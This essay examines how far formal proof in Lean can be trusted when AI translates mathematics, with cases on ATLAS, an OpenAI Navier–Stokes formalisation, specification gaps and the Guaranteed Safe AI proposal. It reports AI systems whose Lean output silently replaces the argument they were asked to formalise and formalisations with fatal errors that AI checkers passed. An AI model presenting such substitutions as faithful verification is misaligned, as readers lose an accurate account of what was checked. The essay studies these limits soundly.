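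These figures need some caution because the report promotes its author's own translation system, which scored 97.4% on the same problems, and doesn't explain how statements were judged correct. It also dates from March 2026, and GPT-5.4, a single general-purpose model, already scored 85.2%, much higher than Aristotle. But even 97.4% leaves about 21 wrong statements among the 823. If a model translates a question and nobody reads the translation, the final answer has an error rate like that of any other language-model output, however good the kernel is.

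A larger project had more serious trouble. In May 2026 a group at Meta announced that its system, ATLAS, had formalised much of 26 mathematics textbooks. Hales lists this among the milestones of autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a prover's language by AI. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, then examined a book for which Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements were formalised, and he couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another user, Brian Nugent, found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. These comments cover individual books, not all 26. But Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, mainly with other AI models, and those models evidently missed a lot.

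### The Navier–Stokes proof

The comments on ATLAS come from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), whose main example is a far more successful formalisation. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can if a suitable external force acts on the fluid. The proof consists of a 166-page paper and more than 400,000 lines of Lean.

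OpenAI's collection of Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, proves that for every positive viscosity there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for ever. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. But they conclude that it doesn't show the argument in the paper to be correct, because the Lean proof uses a different argument.

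They found two differences between the paper and the Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper bounds an effect of pressure by one quantity, while the Lean proof uses a different method and gets a bound that also depends on a second quantity. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that either argument in the paper is wrong. The Lean proof reaches the final theorem without the paper's two bounds, so the theorem doesn't depend on them. But anyone who wanted to use one of those bounds in other research would have no formal proof of it.

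Their simplest example shows how such differences arise. They gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

namely that it is never negative when x is at least −1. With it came a "proof" based on factoring p as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That is wrong, since p(0) is 1 and the factored version gives −1. They asked for the argument in Lean, and ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it will often repair or replace a bad argument on the way. This is helpful to someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true. It is misleading to someone who wants to know whether the original argument works.

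The physicist and blogger Francisco Villatoro replied to Bastounis and colleagues a few days later in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean* (2026). He finds the differences unsurprising because he is sure that an AI wrote the paper after reading the Lean proof. If so, the paper is a loose summary of the code, rather than the code being a bad translation of the paper. Villatoro concludes that people have to validate the code instead of the paper. He goes too far when he adds that a conceptual mistake in any one line would destroy the whole proof. If a lemma in the middle means something its author didn't intend, the kernel has still checked that the lemma is true and that later steps use it correctly. Mistaken meanings threaten the result only in the final statement or the definitions it depends on.

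A mismatch can also arise before anyone writes any Lean code. The official description of the prize problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows a solution with an external force, and OpenAI's theorem settles that version. But most experts were thinking of a fluid with no such force, according to Howlett's Scientific American article *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Three other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't work without an external force. The formal statement matches the official description. The mismatch is between that description and what most specialists wanted to know, which no proof assistant could have detected.

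### How hard faithful translation can be

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The textbook then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r means nothing unless N exists.

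It may not exist. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has a solution for every n, because x₁ can be n and x₂ can be 0. Lean will still accept a natural-looking translation of the textbook's remark about a number that doesn't exist, but the resulting theorem is about the number 1. Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

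To translate such remarks faithfully, a translator would need to know whether N exists. The theorem is that when k is at least 9, no program can decide this for every polynomial, even if it could look up the answer to any instance of the halting problem. The proof uses a known result that a polynomial equation can encode whether a program stops on input n. The equation has no solution exactly when the program never stops, so N exists exactly when the program never stops on some input. Looking up answers to the halting problem would settle any single input, but there are infinitely many inputs. Bastounis and colleagues construct similar examples that are even harder, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

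Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge that, as with other undecidable problems, a translator can still avoid mistakes if it is allowed to answer "I don't know". It could also write "suppose that N exists" into the formal statement. A reader would then see the assumption, but the statement would no longer match the textbook's word for word. The theorem is about an infinite family of polynomials, so it gives no estimate of how often a translator would go wrong on ordinary mathematics, and the failures of ATLAS and Aristotle had simpler causes.

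*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) demonstrates a more practical approach on proofs from Euclid's geometry. Its system, PISTIS, splits a written proof into segments and formalises each one, instead of searching for any proof of the whole theorem. If the written argument has a gap, formalisation should fail at that point. Euclid's proofs are short and orderly, so it is unclear how well this would work on a 166-page paper.

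### Does autoformalisation bring the model back?

Tanswell and Berg think that formal proof doesn't fully solve the problem of trusting a model when the model also translates between the ordinary proof and the formal one. Lean checks the formal proof, but people who want to believe the ordinary proof have to trust that the two correspond. If their only reason to trust this is the model, an opaque system is again part of the justification.

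The usual reply is that anyone who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs to read only the formal statement and its definitions, because the kernel checks the proof. It then doesn't matter whether the formal proof matches the informal one, and a person has checked the translation of the statement.

How well this works depends on the length of the definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem is close to ideal. Its statement is a single line that people wrote, using concepts from Mathlib that experts have checked and many people use. For the classification of finite simple groups, the reply works only if somebody reads 5,600 lines about unfamiliar objects. That is only about one line in 7,700 of Axiom's code, and a few specialists could do it. But until they do, a user who relies on the result is trusting an AI's definitions, and Tanswell and Berg's objection applies.

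The reply also doesn't help people who want to rely on the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues point out that mathematicians value a proof of a famous conjecture largely for its ideas, and that few will read millions of lines of Lean to find them. If they learn the ideas from a faulty informal proof that Lean seems to have verified, they may be worse off than with no informal proof at all.

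### What a correct program is supposed to do

In software, the formal statement is the specification, a precise description of what a program must do. A specification can be true of a program and still leave out something that matters. The theorem about the compression program lean-zip is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, which would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged. The theorem is still valuable, because losing data is the worst thing such a program can do and a user will easily notice if files don't get smaller. Other omissions are harder to notice. If the specification for a sorting program only requires it to return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

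Verified programs also depend on assumptions about the rest of the system. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connected the programs to the network and the disk, and none were in the verified protocols.

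This is a good result for formal proof in one way, since the verified parts held up. It also suggests where errors will remain as AI makes proofs easier to produce. If the same model writes a program, its proof and its specification, and nobody reads the specification, all three may contain the same misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

### Claims in ordinary language

A similar method can check arguments written in English. FoVer, a system from 2025, has a language model translate a piece of reasoning into first-order logic, so that an automated prover can test whether each conclusion follows. The prover's part is dependable, but English sentences often have more than one logical form. "Every patient saw a doctor" can mean either of these:

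- For every patient there is some doctor whom that patient saw.
- There is one doctor whom every patient saw.

Suppose the conclusion drawn from this sentence is that a single doctor could have infected all the patients. The argument fails on the first reading and may succeed on the second. A model that has made this mistake may well use the second reading when it translates the sentence, and the prover will then accept the argument. Because the translation error and the reasoning error have the same source, the check is least reliable when the model has reasoned badly, which is when it is most needed.

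Arguments in English also leave out premises that everyone knows. The prover will reject many good arguments unless the model adds these premises during translation, but a model that is allowed to add premises can add a false one that makes the argument valid. Listing the added premises for a person to read would help, much as it helps that Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

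The most ambitious plan to use proof outside mathematics is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose that developers should have to produce a certificate of safety before they put a powerful AI system to use. The certificate would need three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world outside it;
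- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

The verifier does what Lean's kernel does, and the other two parts make up the statement to be proved. For a theorem about whole numbers, people can write the statement in one line. Here the statement has to describe the relevant part of the physical world and define what counts as harm.

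Andrew Dickson set out the main criticism later in 2024, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that a proof is about symbols and gives strong guarantees about the world only if the symbols describe it accurately. Nobody has a model of human biology or society good enough to prove that an AI's actions will never cause serious harm. Even a perfect model would need detailed initial measurements of the world. Dickson also doubts that a certificate could be checked as easily as a mathematical proof, because an inspector would have to confirm that the physical system matches its description.

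Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this. Their world models can include uncertainty by allowing for a range of possible outcomes, and a proof that covers the whole range also covers the real outcome if it falls within that range. But if the range is very wide, it may be impossible to prove that any useful action is safe. They also describe several levels of rigour for each part of their approach, so a project could begin with weaker guarantees than a full proof.

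The proposal is more plausible for narrow tasks. In aircraft collision avoidance, a few numbers describe each situation, and engineers can state in advance which turns are dangerous. A general-purpose assistant may give medical advice in one conversation and write software in the next. Its developers would have to describe the effects of both before they had a statement to prove, and people would have to read that description as carefully as they read the definitions in Axiom's theorem.
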